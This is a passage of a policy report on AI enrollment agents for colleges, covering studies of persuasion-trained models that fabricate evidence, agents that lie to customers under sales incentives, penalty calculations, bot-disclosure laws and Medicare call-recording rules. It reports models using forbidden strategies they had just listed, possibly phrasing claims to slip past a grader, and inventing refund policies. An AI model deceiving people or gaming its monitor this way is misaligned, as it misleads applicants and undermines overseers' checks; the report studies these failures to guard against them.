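| The same instructions, plus a penalty of 0.3 for each forbidden strategy used | 55 to 57 percent fewer after training, or 61 to 72 percent when the model had also practiced on honest arguments by GPT-5.4 mini |
| Practice at recognizing fabrications | Nearly perfect recognition, but almost no change in behavior |

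In some games, the model correctly listed the strategies its instructions forbade in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. Similarly, Ashford's recruiters broke written rules they knew, because the company judged them on enrollments.

Training the model to recognize fabrications failed for much the same reason. The model learned to tell true claims from invented ones but had no incentive to stop making claims up.

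The penalty worked best, but it limited how persuasive the models became. With the penalty alone, the average gain in the juror's belief rose by 27 percent for the smaller model and 26 percent for the larger. Adding practice on GPT-5.4 mini's arguments raised these figures to 31 and 49 percent. Without any remedy, training had raised the gain by about 75 and 130 percent, though from a different starting point. An enrollment office that judges software by results would consider the honest version worse.

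Most of what the penalty removed was also coercion, while false and distorted claims were harder to eliminate. One possible reason is that the researchers penalized a model by a flat 0.3 per game if it fabricated anything, however many claims it made up. Cutting its fabrications from six to one therefore wouldn't have lowered the penalty, but cutting them to zero would have. The researchers were already counting fabricated claims, so they could have penalized each one instead.

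The same model that administered the penalty also graded the results, so the prosecutors may have learned to phrase their claims in ways it missed. Doctoral students checked the grader's verdicts on 30 games, some of them played by models halfway through training with the penalty, and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts. This is reassuring, but 30 games is a small sample, and the longer a model trains, the more chance it has to find phrasings the grader misses.

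### Sales pressure without special training

Many colleges will buy or rent an agent and never train the underlying model. Two August 2026 studies examined models that had an incentive to mislead but no special training. Neither involved selling to consumers, though both put the models under commercial pressure.

#### Customers who were owed a refund

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers from four US universities tested 18 models as customer-service agents. They first asked each model a neutral question, such as whether the customer's record and the store's policy entitled her to a refund to her card. They scored a conversation for deception only if the model had answered correctly. This ruled out ignorance as the explanation if the agent later told the customer that no such refund was possible.

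Before the conversation, each agent received a private note about the company's interests. In the refund cases, the note included a warning that cash refunds would count against the agent's performance and an instruction to avoid a refund "by any means available to you." The note didn't mention lying, but that wording comes close to an instruction to lie.

The models made false claims in about a quarter of the scored conversations on average when they had such notes, compared with at most about 2 percent without them for any model the researchers reported. This comparison is good evidence that the incentive itself caused most of the deception.

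Individual models varied widely around this average. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made no false claims under the incentive, and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of its conversations. A college's choice of model could therefore matter as much as the rules it chooses. A vendor that switches to a cheaper model could make an agent more or less honest without changing its instructions.

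In some conversations, the agent made a false claim about a side issue, such as an invented fee, but still told the customer about the remedy. The researchers did a second count for 15 of the models, including only lies from conversations where the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed, and the average fell from 22 to 15 percent.

The closest parallel in recruiting is the alleged insistence at Colorado Technical University that students could cancel only by phone. Canceling a subscription was one of the study's eight situations, and 95 percent of the lies the researchers examined there involved a made-up policy. (That figure includes lies by models that they had explicitly told to deceive.)

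The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B to favor the outcome the company wanted. Its rate of lying did not clearly rise, which complicates the findings from the courtroom game. One method of training it to favor what the customer was owed reduced the rate from 51 to 40 percent. Rewarding a model for the company's preferred result evidently doesn't always make it lie more. But this model was already lying in about half of its conversations, and it had few successful examples to learn from, since only 10 percent of its practice conversations ended the way the company wanted.

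#### Competing vending businesses

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models running simulated vending-machine businesses. Usually four models competed for a simulated year, each scored on its own profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The models sent one another 2,583 emails about stock, prices and payments.

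The researchers classified 12.6 percent of these emails as misaligned. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained a false factual claim, and most of the others were proposals to fix prices or attempts to manipulate the recipient. The models that earned the most when running a business alone were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails.

The researchers found little evidence of deliberate lying. They could read a summary of the model's reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and their main AI judge found no explicit intention to deceive in any of them. Summaries can leave things out, but many of the errors look like carelessness. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their own bank records. In 73 percent of these cases, the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day.

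So an enrollment agent with access to student records may still misstate them. It could open an applicant's file and tell her that her transcript has arrived when it hasn't. It would be safer for ordinary software to copy the status from the record into the message. Even in emails that the researchers considered neutral, the agents also carried out only 31.5 percent of the transfers of money or goods they had promised. A college should not let its agent promise that someone will review a student's old credits unless the message also creates a task for a staff member.

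The study provides weaker evidence than the refund study about the effect of incentives, because it had no comparison group of agents that didn't compete for profit. It therefore can't show how many of the false claims came from the pressure to make money and how many from confusion during a long task. The recipients were also rival businesses, which have more reason than a prospective student to doubt what they read.

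### How large a penalty has to be

Penalties did the most to reduce misconduct in the courtroom game. A simple calculation gives the minimum size a penalty must be.

Set the reward for one enrollment at 1. If the agent is truthful, the applicant enrolls with probability p. If it makes a certain false claim, the probability rises by d, to p + d. A monitor catches the false claim with probability q and then deducts a penalty P. The agent's expected scores are:

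- truthful: p
- with the false claim: p + d − qP

The truthful answer scores higher only if qP is greater than d, so the penalty must satisfy

P > d / q

Suppose a false claim adds 3 percentage points to the chance of enrollment (d = 0.03) and the monitor catches one in five such claims (q = 0.2). The penalty must then exceed 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15, or 15 percent of the reward for an enrollment. This threshold doesn't depend on p, the original chance of enrollment.

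That sounds easy to achieve, but the answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Effect of the false claim | Monitor catches all | Catches 1 in 5 | Catches 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 points (d = 0.03) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Adds 50 points (d = 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

The bottom row describes someone like the home health aide, whose decision depends on one answer about the license. A penalty of 0.15 would deter small exaggerations to most applicants but do almost nothing to protect her. A college could set the penalty high enough for the worst cases, or it could have the model send an approved answer about licenses instead of writing its own.

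The right-hand column resembles the situation at Ashford, where compliance staff scored less than 1 percent of calls. Software can check every message, but this does not make q equal to 1, because q depends on how often the check recognizes a false claim.

A monitor will also flag some true statements by mistake. If it does this with probability f, the truthful agent's expected score falls to p − fP, and the condition becomes P > d / (q − f). With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the penalty in the first example has to rise from 0.15 to 0.20. If the monitor flags true statements as often as false ones, no penalty will work. When there are false alarms, very large penalties also teach the agent to avoid whole subjects, such as licenses, which makes it much less useful to a nurse.

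The courtroom game fits this calculation well. The original training had no penalty, so any fabrication that swayed the juror increased the reward. The later penalty of 0.3 was a third of the most a prosecutor could gain against a stubborn juror, so inventing a decisive piece of evidence could still increase the total reward even if the monitor caught every fabrication. Additional fabrications in the same game brought no further penalty.

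Customers catch some lies themselves. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, simulated customers who distrusted the agent detected 72 percent of its lies, and trusting ones detected 32 percent, averaged over the 11 models that lied most. If every detected lie led to a penalty, a lie with d = 0.03 would require a penalty of about 0.04 with the distrustful customers and 0.09 with the trusting ones. But these customers could look up the company's policy during the chat. Few applicants can check a job-placement rate that way, and an applicant who does catch a lie may just stop replying. The college would have to ask people why they left and deduct the penalty itself.

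### From small models to a college's agent

Colleges are unlikely to use the models in the two training experiments. The main ones had 4 to 8 billion parameters and were far smaller and weaker than the leading commercial models. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters but tested nothing larger. Some of the commercial models in the refund study were almost perfectly honest under pressure, which suggests that a college could start with a more honest model. Neither training experiment used such a model, so it is unknown whether its honesty would last through 100 rounds of training on enrollments.

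Commercial suppliers may not prevent customers from training models to sell. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job for election messages but allowed the one for sales. El and Zou did not report whether the sales model's pitches became less accurate.

The simulated audiences are a larger limitation, because El and Zou's buyers could not walk away, ask a friend or return the product, and the juror never found out that the surveillance video didn't exist. Real applicants can do some of these things, so a false claim may help an agent less than it did in the games. But an agent trained on enrollments is rewarded long before the applicants find out what the degree is worth.

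A college could avoid this problem by rewarding the agent for a result that can be measured sooner than graduation and that false claims would lower. For example, it could use the follow-up questions suggested for the American Public University System's applicants and score the agent on how many people answer them correctly. People who decided not to enroll would have to count as much as those who did.

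#### Testing scripts instead of training models

A college can also reward deception without training a model. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, got AI buyers better prices in negotiations by changing only their instructions. They gave the buyers sequences of emotional instructions, such as "You feel angry," and had them bargain with AI sellers. They kept the sequences that saved the most money in the fewest rounds, combined and altered them, and tried again. The researchers did not measure whether the resulting buyers also made more false statements.

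A college does something similar if it tests two scripts and keeps the more successful one. If 5 percent of applicants enroll after an honest script and 8 percent after one that exaggerates how many credits will transfer, the college would need about 1,060 applicants per script to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. A small college with 50,000 names on file could run that test many times.

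## Laws that require a sales bot to identify itself

Besides the rules against misrepresenting a degree, a newer group of laws covers what an enrollment agent lets people believe about itself, mainly whether it is a person or a machine. The conditions that trigger these laws vary so much that the same text message can be legal in Utah and illegal in Maine.

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A college names its AI enrollment agent Emma. On Monday the agent texts a woman who asked for a brochure: "Hi, it's Emma from admissions! Still thinking about nursing?" On Tuesday it calls her using a realistic synthetic voice. The agent generates its own wording, and nobody at the college reviews it first.

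| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person must learn, and when | Enforcement and maximum penalty | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Intent to pass as human in order to deceive people about the content | That it is a bot; no set time | No penalty of its own; probably $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law | Yes, since July 2019 |
| Utah | A clear request | That it is generative AI, once the person asks | Division of Consumer Protection; $2,500 per violation | Yes, in this form since May 2025, with later amendments |
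| Maine | A reasonable consumer might think it is human | That it is not human; no set time | Attorney general; $10,000 per intentional violation | Yes, since September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Any direct interaction, unless it is obvious | That it is AI, at the first interaction | Mainly national authorities; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, since August 2, 2026 |
| US telephone rules | A sales call in an artificial voice | Who is calling, at the start; the person must also have consented beforehand | Federal regulators, and private suits for $500 to $1,500 per call | Yes, and for AI voices since 2024 |

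### Emma in California, Utah and Maine

California's law is the oldest of the three state laws and the easiest to satisfy. It took effect on July 1, 2019, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the state would have to prove both that someone used a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" and that the purpose was to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message to encourage a purchase.

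The law applies only to a college that passes its bot off as human and knows that something the bot says is false. The college can therefore hide the fact that Emma is software if everything Emma texts about the nursing program is true. The law also doesn't apply if Emma quotes a false job-placement rate that the college believes. A college that knows the rate is false is already breaking other laws, and those violations are easier to prove because they don't require intent.

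The law also covers only bots that operate online. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law but stalled in committee in August 2025, defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app. Under that definition, the law covers a chat window on the college's website but not Emma's phone call, and probably not the text message.

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a seller to disclose that its agent is AI only after a person makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or with AI. Asking Emma "Are you a real person?" would count, but "Which office are you in?" probably wouldn't, even though someone who asks that evidently thinks Emma is human. A college can avoid having to judge such questions because the law's safe harbor protects it if the agent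 discloses that it is AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

Utah has a stricter rule that requires disclosure at the start of risky conversations, including those involving personalized financial advice. Advice about student loans seems to qualify, but the rule applies only to people in certain licensed or certified occupations, which do not appear to include college recruiting.

The Utah Legislature also limited the duty to software that produces "non-scripted outputs." The texting service that Career Step used chose from pre-approved replies, so it probably could have avoided answering "Are you a real person?" without breaking this law.

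The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) is much broader. It requires neither intent nor a request, and it covers "any other computer technology" as well as chatbots, in text and in speech. A seller breaks it by using this technology with consumers in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a human, unless the seller clearly tells them they aren't. Emma's Monday text almost certainly breaks it, because it uses a human name and a department and gives no hint that it comes from software. Tuesday's call breaks it in the same way. Intent matters only for the fine, since the Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures* allows a fine of up to $10,000 for each intentional violation.

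Maine's rule took effect on September 23, 2025, according to CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*. The statute does not specify when the notice must be given, so a college might argue that Emma can give it just before hanging up. That argument looks weak because the woman would have spent the whole call believing Emma was human. All three state laws could lose force if federal efforts to override state AI laws succeed.

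### Emma in Europe

Of the five rules, only the one reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires nearly every agent to identify itself without being asked. People must be told that they are interacting with an AI system no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

An American college that recruits students in Dublin must also comply, because the law applies to foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the college rents a vendor's standard product, the vendor is probably the provider, but the college probably becomes the provider if it commissions its own agent and launches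 it under the college's name.

In guidelines published that July, the European Commission (2026) explained what it expects of agents like Emma. The guidelines are not binding, as William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out, but national authorities will probably follow them. They contain several points that matter for recruiting:

- Calling the agent an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a notice in the terms and conditions.
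- On the telephone, the agent should say at the beginning that it is AI. A distinctive tone does not suffice.
- The agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting.
- It must identify itself again if someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it.
- In riskier settings, such as financial advice and insurance, periodic reminders are likely to be necessary.

If someone asked Emma, "Which office are you in?", the fourth point would require it to explain that it is software. A Monday text that met the guidelines might begin, "I'm Emma, an AI system that answers questions for Lakeview College."

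According to the European Commission, a college must identify its bot even if staff could step into the chat at any time. The exception covers messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent, when that person is the one mainly talking to the applicant. Relying on this exception would remove most of the savings that lead a college to buy an agent.

### Consent to an artificial voice

American telephone law deals mainly with permission to call. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Emma's Tuesday call therefore falls under rules that Congress and the FCC developed for recorded messages.

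Under the eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, a for-profit college needs the woman's prior written consent before Emma can call her mobile phone to sell her a program. A tax-exempt nonprofit, or a company calling on its behalf, also needs her prior consent, but it doesn't have to be in writing. The for-profit company that recruits for Grand Canyon University therefore benefits from the university's nonprofit status. Nonprofits can also make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent.

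Written consent is no longer required everywhere. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided that oral consent satisfies the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026). The ruling applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

A written consent form must mention calls in an "artificial or prerecorded voice," so the woman may technically have received notice weeks before Emma called. But few people who tick such a box to get a brochure will connect it with a friendly caller named Emma.

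According to Plainstamp, a website that summarizes disclosure rules, Emma must name the business responsible for the call at the start and also give a callback number. "This is Emma, calling from Lakeview College" would meet the first requirement. Emma does not have to say that it is AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a bill, H.R. 1027, that would require this disclosure in robocalls that use AI to imitate a human.

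These consent rules probably don't apply to Monday's text. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) explains that they cover texts only if the sender uses an automatic dialing system. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, that term has meant equipment with a random or sequential number generator. A college doesn't need such equipment to text people on its own list.

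The telephone rules do give the woman a strong right to make Emma stop calling. According to the eCFR, she can withdraw her consent by any reasonable means, and the college must comply within ten business days. Telling Emma "Please leave me alone" should be enough, and a language model can easily recognize that request.

This right may shrink, because a draft order that the FCC circulated in September 2026 would let callers choose a single method for withdrawing consent. Businesses had complained about the cost of processing requests in every possible form, and some consumer advocates accepted a single method if it was easy and automated. The complaint about cost is hard to take seriously from a college that uses a language model on the phone. Under the draft order, Emma could understand the woman's request to stop calling and still call again because she hadn't filled in a web form. Aidan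 Peters alleges that Colorado Technical University similarly told students who tried to cancel by email to phone instead.

### Why sellers would rather disclose late

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 percent. Customers who heard the disclosure were curt and thought the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

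The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or when customers had used AI before. Since far more people have now used a chatbot, 80 percent is probably too high an estimate for today. Boundless Learning's impression that people open up more to its self-declared AI caller than to its staff is also consistent with a smaller drop, though it is only an anecdote.

Some distrust of AI remains, however. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who did not. The experiments did not involve sales calls, so they are weak evidence of how many customers Emma would lose.

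Even a much smaller loss than 80 percent could make hiding profitable. Take the small college imagined earlier, whose agent contacts 50,000 people and brings in 100 extra students worth $5 million in tuition. Maine's maximum fine for 50,000 intentional violations would be $500 million, but a court could impose far less. At Ashford's $18 a call, 50,000 undisclosed conversations would cost $900,000, which is 18 percent of the extra tuition. The college would come out ahead by hiding Emma's nature if disclosure would have cost it more than 18 of the 100 students. (This compares the fine with revenue, not profit, but it also assumes that the state proves every violation.)

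A college can obey the law and still choose the least noticeable disclosure allowed. In Utah, it can wait until someone asks whether they are talking to a bot. Elsewhere, it might call Emma a "digital advisor" and hope people don't realize that this means a bot. A rule that specifies both when the bot must identify itself and what it must say, as the European guidelines nearly do, leaves less room for such choices.

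The 2019 experiment could also help the FTC, which has no specific rule about bots and would have to apply its ordinary test for deception to Emma. "Hi, it's Emma from admissions" gives the impression of a human, and the 80 percent fall in purchases after disclosure is strong evidence that this impression is material. A college would answer that the experiment is old and that its own applicants no longer mind. To support this, it would have to compare enrollment with and without the disclosure. If enrollment were the same, the college would have had no reason to hide that Emma is a bot.

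### Believing a machine

Suppose Emma complies and opens every conversation by saying it is AI, then tells the woman that 94 percent of graduates find jobs in their field. Knowing that Emma is AI gives the woman no particular reason to doubt the number. She may even trust it more because she assumes that software looks figures up and earns no commission.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether disclosure makes AI less persuasive. About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had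 no significant effect on how far people's views moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

This seems to conflict with earlier findings that people rate an argument as less persuasive when it carries an AI label. Both can be true, because people may give an argument a low rating and still believe what it claims. The experiment used single messages about policy, and no participant was deciding whether to spend $50,000. Still, its result is compatible with the 2019 finding that customers cut the conversation short when they learned early that they were talking to a chatbot, because a label can make people leave while those who stay may believe as much as they would have without it.

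Identity disclosure therefore protects people who would rather not deal with a machine, which is a reasonable goal. Other information would be more useful to the woman who keeps listening after the disclosure.

### Telling people what the agent is for

An agent could disclose its incentives. Under the European guidance, an agent should name whoever it acts for, but this reveals only a small part of those incentives. None of the five laws requires a college to reveal how it pays the vendor or what it rewards the software for. A fuller disclosure might read, "I'm an AI system that Lakeview College uses to recruit students. The college judges me partly by how many people enroll." This would be accurate for Belmont University's agent, whose contract renewal depends partly on enrollments, and applicants would know which of the agent's claims to check.

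Experiments with human advisers give reason for caution about relying on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When the estimators knew about this incentive, they discounted the advice somewhat, but the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimates were less accurate than when the incentive was secret. The researchers suggested that disclosure made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate and led them to compensate for the discount they expected.

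Training could make software compensate in the same way, even though it has no conscience to ease. In the courtroom experiments, models trained only to persuade fabricated more when jurors were harder to convince. If a college adds a frank disclosure but keeps rewarding Emma for enrollments during training, the training will favor whatever overcomes the applicants' new suspicion. An incentive disclosure is probably safe only if the college also checks the agent's claims or stops rewarding it for enrollments.

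### Putting official figures in the conversation

The other possibility is to give the woman reliable numbers. Since 2015 the Education Department has published costs, graduation rates and former students' earnings on its College Scorecard website. Hurwitz and Smith (2018), in *Student Responsiveness to Earnings Data in the College Scorecard*, studied where high school students sent their SAT scores before and after the site's launch. Colleges with 10 percent higher reported earnings received about 2.4 percent more scores. The researchers found no such response to reported costs or graduation rates, and the response to earnings came mostly from students at well-resourced high schools.

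Ashford and Career Education phoned a different group of people. A working mother who gets a call from Emma has probably never opened the Scorecard, so a law that only required the college to link to it would likely do little for her.

A trial in Chile had more success by showing students the figures as they applied for loans. For *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*, Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman (2015) worked with the education ministry to show randomly chosen applicants what graduates of particular programs earned and what those programs cost. Total enrollment hardly changed, but poorer students became a few percent less likely to choose programs with low returns. The effect was small, but it came from a single online exposure that cost almost nothing per student.

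An enrollment agent could give such figures even closer to the moment a student decides. When the woman asks whether nursing graduates find work, the software could put the program's official earnings and graduation rate at the start of Emma's reply, and it could show them again before sending her a link to the loan forms. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes enrollments, but a college that already runs two versions of a script could test it within a term.

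The figures would need to be read carefully, because earnings for a whole university can hide a weak program. Official data is also missing where applicants most need it. For example, the Scorecard covers only schools that take federal student aid, so it doesn't include Career Step.

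## Recording and auditing sales conversations: Medicare plans as a working example

Rules about what an enrollment agent must disclose work only if somebody checks the conversations. No general federal rule requires American colleges to record these conversations. Firms that sell private Medicare plans must record their sales calls, so Medicare provides some evidence of what recordings can and can't do.

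Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Enrollees can use the government's coverage or join a Medicare Advantage plan run by a private insurer. Separate private plans cover prescription drugs. Choosing a plan is a bit like choosing a degree, because the product is complicated and many people decide on the phone with a broker who earns a commission. About 10.5 million people discuss their options with a broker each year, according to *Keep the transcript; Don't delete the audio* (Allton, 2026).

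### What Medicare sellers must record and say

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, holds insurers responsible for the outside firms that sell their plans. In its marketing guidelines, CMS requires those firms to record all marketing, sales and enrollment calls "in their entirety," including the audio of calls made over the web. Most of the rules about how these conversations take place date from 2022 and 2023, and CMS loosened several of them in April 2026, effective October 1.

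| | Before October 2026 | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of marketing and sales calls | Keep for 10 years | Keep for 6 years; a full transcript can replace the audio after 3 |
| Enrollment records | Keep for 10 years | Keep for 10 years |
| Statement that other plans exist | Within the first minute of the call | Before any discussion of benefits |
| Wait between agreeing to a sales appointment and holding it | 48 hours, with two exceptions | None |
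| Gap between an educational event and a sales event in the same place | 12 hours | None, if people know the sales event is starting and have a chance to leave |
| Words such as "best" in advertisements | Only with a source | Allowed, unless misleading |

The changes to waiting times, advertising and recordings appear in Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary. The details about transcripts come from Allton, and the new timing of the statement comes from a guide for brokers by Ritter Insurance Marketing. According to that guide, brokers now have to record only calls that end in an enrollment. This seems to conflict with a rule that sets a separate retention period for marketing calls. If the guide is right, the change would be a serious loss for auditors, who also need recordings of sales pitches that failed.

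According to Wakely's *Summary of CMS's Contract Year 2027 Proposed Rule for Medicare Programs* (2026), CMS had considered going further, with options that included accepting transcripts from the start and not requiring any record of the sales part of a call. Allton, who advises brokers on using AI, reports that CMS estimated deleting audio would save a typical broker about $67 a year. He thinks brokers should keep the audio anyway, because a transcript leaves out tone of voice, which is often what people disagree about when a customer says she felt pushed. A college should likewise keep the audio if its enrollment agent speaks, but a transcript is a complete record of the conversation if the agent only texts.

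#### The statement about other plans

Brokers who sell only some of the plans in an area must say so and tell people where to find the rest. In the Federal Register (2025), CMS explained that it introduced this requirement after listening to sales calls and hearing how confused customers were. In 2023 it began requiring brokers to also say how many insurers and plans they represent, and to make the statement within the first minute of the call.

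CMS later decided that the first minute was too early, because brokers often use it to find out whether the caller can change plans. This is reasonable, but software can check a 60-second limit more easily than the new deadline, which depends on when a "discussion of benefits" begins. CMS asked the public for help defining that phrase. In CMS's view, mentioning that nearly all insurers offer dental care would not count.

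Sellers must also send the statement in emails and online chats, so that requirement would apply to an AI agent that sells Medicare plans by text. But the recording rule refers to calls, so a similar rule for colleges should cover "conversations," or it may miss most of what enrollment agents do.

#### The 48-hour wait

Before a personal sales appointment, a broker and customer must agree on the kinds of plan they will discuss. CMS has changed the required wait between this agreement and the appointment several times. It set a standard of 48 hours "when practicable" in 2011, dropped it in 2021, restored a stricter version in 2023, and has now dropped that version.

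CMS argued that the wait offered no "quantifiable protection" and burdened people who live far away or lack transportation. It added that vulnerable people often have relatives to help them, and that people misled by a broker may get a chance to change plans or return to their old one. That chance is an advantage over college, where a misled student may wait years to have a loan cancelled. The argument about relatives is weaker, because a wait gives people time to call them.

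The evidence against the wait was not quantifiable either. CMS called some of the comments from the industry and others "anecdotal and hypothetical." The agency could have kept the wait in some randomly chosen counties and compared them with the rest on how many people later asked to switch plans.

The argument about travel doesn't apply to software, because an AI enrollment agent can text someone again two days later at almost no cost. A waiting period before signing would therefore be much less of a burden for a college that uses one.

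#### Commissions with a ceiling

Medicare insurers may pay brokers for enrollments up to a limit set by CMS, while colleges that take federal aid may not pay recruiters for enrollments. For 2026, the limit on a new Medicare Advantage enrollment was just under $700 in most states, and half that for each yearly renewal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Broker and agent requirements* (2011) also set the renewal limit for drug plans at half the initial amount. The limit covers bonuses and gifts as well as commissions, according to PocketLaw's *Agent, broker, and other third party requirements*.

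A limit on commissions stops insurers from outbidding one another for a broker's recommendation. Brokers still have an incentive to sell a plan, because they earn no such commission if the customer stays with the government's own coverage. Insurers also pay marketing firms for services such as training, and the limit doesn't cover these payments. CMS tried to include them in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked the change.

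### Whether recording reduced complaints

CMS received 15,497 complaints about marketing in 2020 and 39,617 in the first eleven months of 2021, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which opposed the recent loosening of the rules. The monthly average rose from about 1,290 to about 3,600. CMS used these figures to help justify stricter rules, but they end almost a year before the recording requirement took effect in October 2022, so they don't measure its effect.

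Later complaint counts would also be hard to interpret. The statement about other plans became compulsory at the same time as recording, and CMS soon began to review more television advertisements. It rejected more than 1,500 from 2023 on, according to Georgetown CHIR's *How CMS Policies to Reverse Protections for Medicare Beneficiaries*. If complaints fell, any of these measures could have been the reason. Recording could also increase complaints, since people may be more willing to complain when a tape can prove them right.

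A bigger problem is that people only complain about what they notice. After the statement about other plans became compulsory, CMS reviewed hundreds of recorded calls. In more than 80 percent of them, the seller discussed only one plan from one insurer. Sellers rarely, if ever, told customers that several plans were available in their area, even when the sellers had looked up others. Very few of these customers would have complained, because they didn't know what they had missed. Even the 39,617 complaints of 2021 amount to fewer than 4 for every 1,000 people who talk to a broker in a year.

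The recordings were therefore most useful for finding a problem that complaints had mostly missed. CMS responded in 2023 by requiring sellers to state how many insurers and plans they represented. It is unclear whether sellers discussed more plans afterward.

Enforcement outside CMS has also reached lead generators, the firms that supply brokers with customers. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports settlements totaling $145 million with two lead generators that allegedly misled people looking for comprehensive health insurance. The settlements were not specifically about Medicare, and they do not show whether recording calls deters brokers.

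### Government mystery shoppers

Recordings show what sellers told real customers, but an auditor may not know enough about a customer to tell whether the advice was right. Mystery shopping avoids this problem because the customer's circumstances are invented, so the auditor knows them. CMS has had mystery shoppers call the numbers in Medicare advertisements. In October 2022 it told insurers that some brokers had unduly pressured the shoppers or had not given them enough accurate information to make a decision.

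In 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent undercover applicants to 15 for-profit colleges to test their recruiting. It tested each college twice, once with an applicant poor enough to qualify for federal grants and once with a richer one. Staff at four colleges encouraged applicants to commit fraud, for example by telling one to leave $250,000 in savings off his aid form. Staff at all 15 made statements that GAO considered deceptive or otherwise questionable.

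GAO also entered the details of four invented people on websites that match students with colleges. One of the four received more than 180 phone calls in a month.

GAO did not choose the 15 colleges at random, so finding questionable statements at all of them doesn't prove that the whole industry misled people. It picked some because they got nearly all their revenue from federal aid. One questionable statement was enough to count against a college, so the test also doesn't measure how often recruiters made such statements.

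In November 2010, GAO reissued its findings with changes to many of the examples, most of which added context that made the recruiters look somewhat better. The industry saw this as evidence of bias, while GAO stood by its overall conclusion. The corrections don't explain away the advice to hide $250,000, but they made it easier for colleges to dismiss the other findings. GAO could have avoided much of this by having a second person compare every example with the full recording before publication. Anyone who audits an enrollment agent should do the same and publish the messages before and after a disputed sentence.

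Mystery shoppers can also find omissions. The Federal Register describes a study in which shoppers contacted State Health Insurance Assistance Programs, which give free, impartial advice about Medicare. More than 94 percent of the answers about how private plans differ from government coverage were accurate. But when shoppers posed as people who qualified for both Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, fewer than half of the counselors mentioned the plans designed for people with both. These counselors earn no commissions, so an auditor can't assume that every omission comes from a sales incentive.

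### Test conversations before launch

A college can test an enrollment agent much more thoroughly than GAO could test 15 colleges. It can write a set of invented applicants, have another language model play them, and hold hundreds of conversations with each one overnight. The applicants should include people for whom the honest answer is discouraging:

- a home health aide whose state will not accept the nursing degree
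- a man who thinks he is applying for a warehouse job
- a student with 69 old credits who asks how many will count
- a woman who wants the total price of a doctorate
- someone who asks to talk to her sister before signing, and someone who asks the agent to stop writing

The college should write down in advance what the agent must tell each person and what it must not say. For example, the agent must tell the aide that she couldn't take the licensing exam in her state. If the testers decide what counts as a good answer only after reading the agent's reply, they will probably be too lenient with a fluent one.

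Each simulated applicant should have more than one conversation with the agent, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and get it wrong in some conversations. The applicants should also express doubts, change the subject and ask again, because an agent may answer a question about a license correctly at first, then soften the answer when the applicant sounds disappointed.

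The college should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the instructions. It should also keep some of the test applicants secret from whoever adjusts the agent. Otherwise, the agent may improve only with the test applicants.

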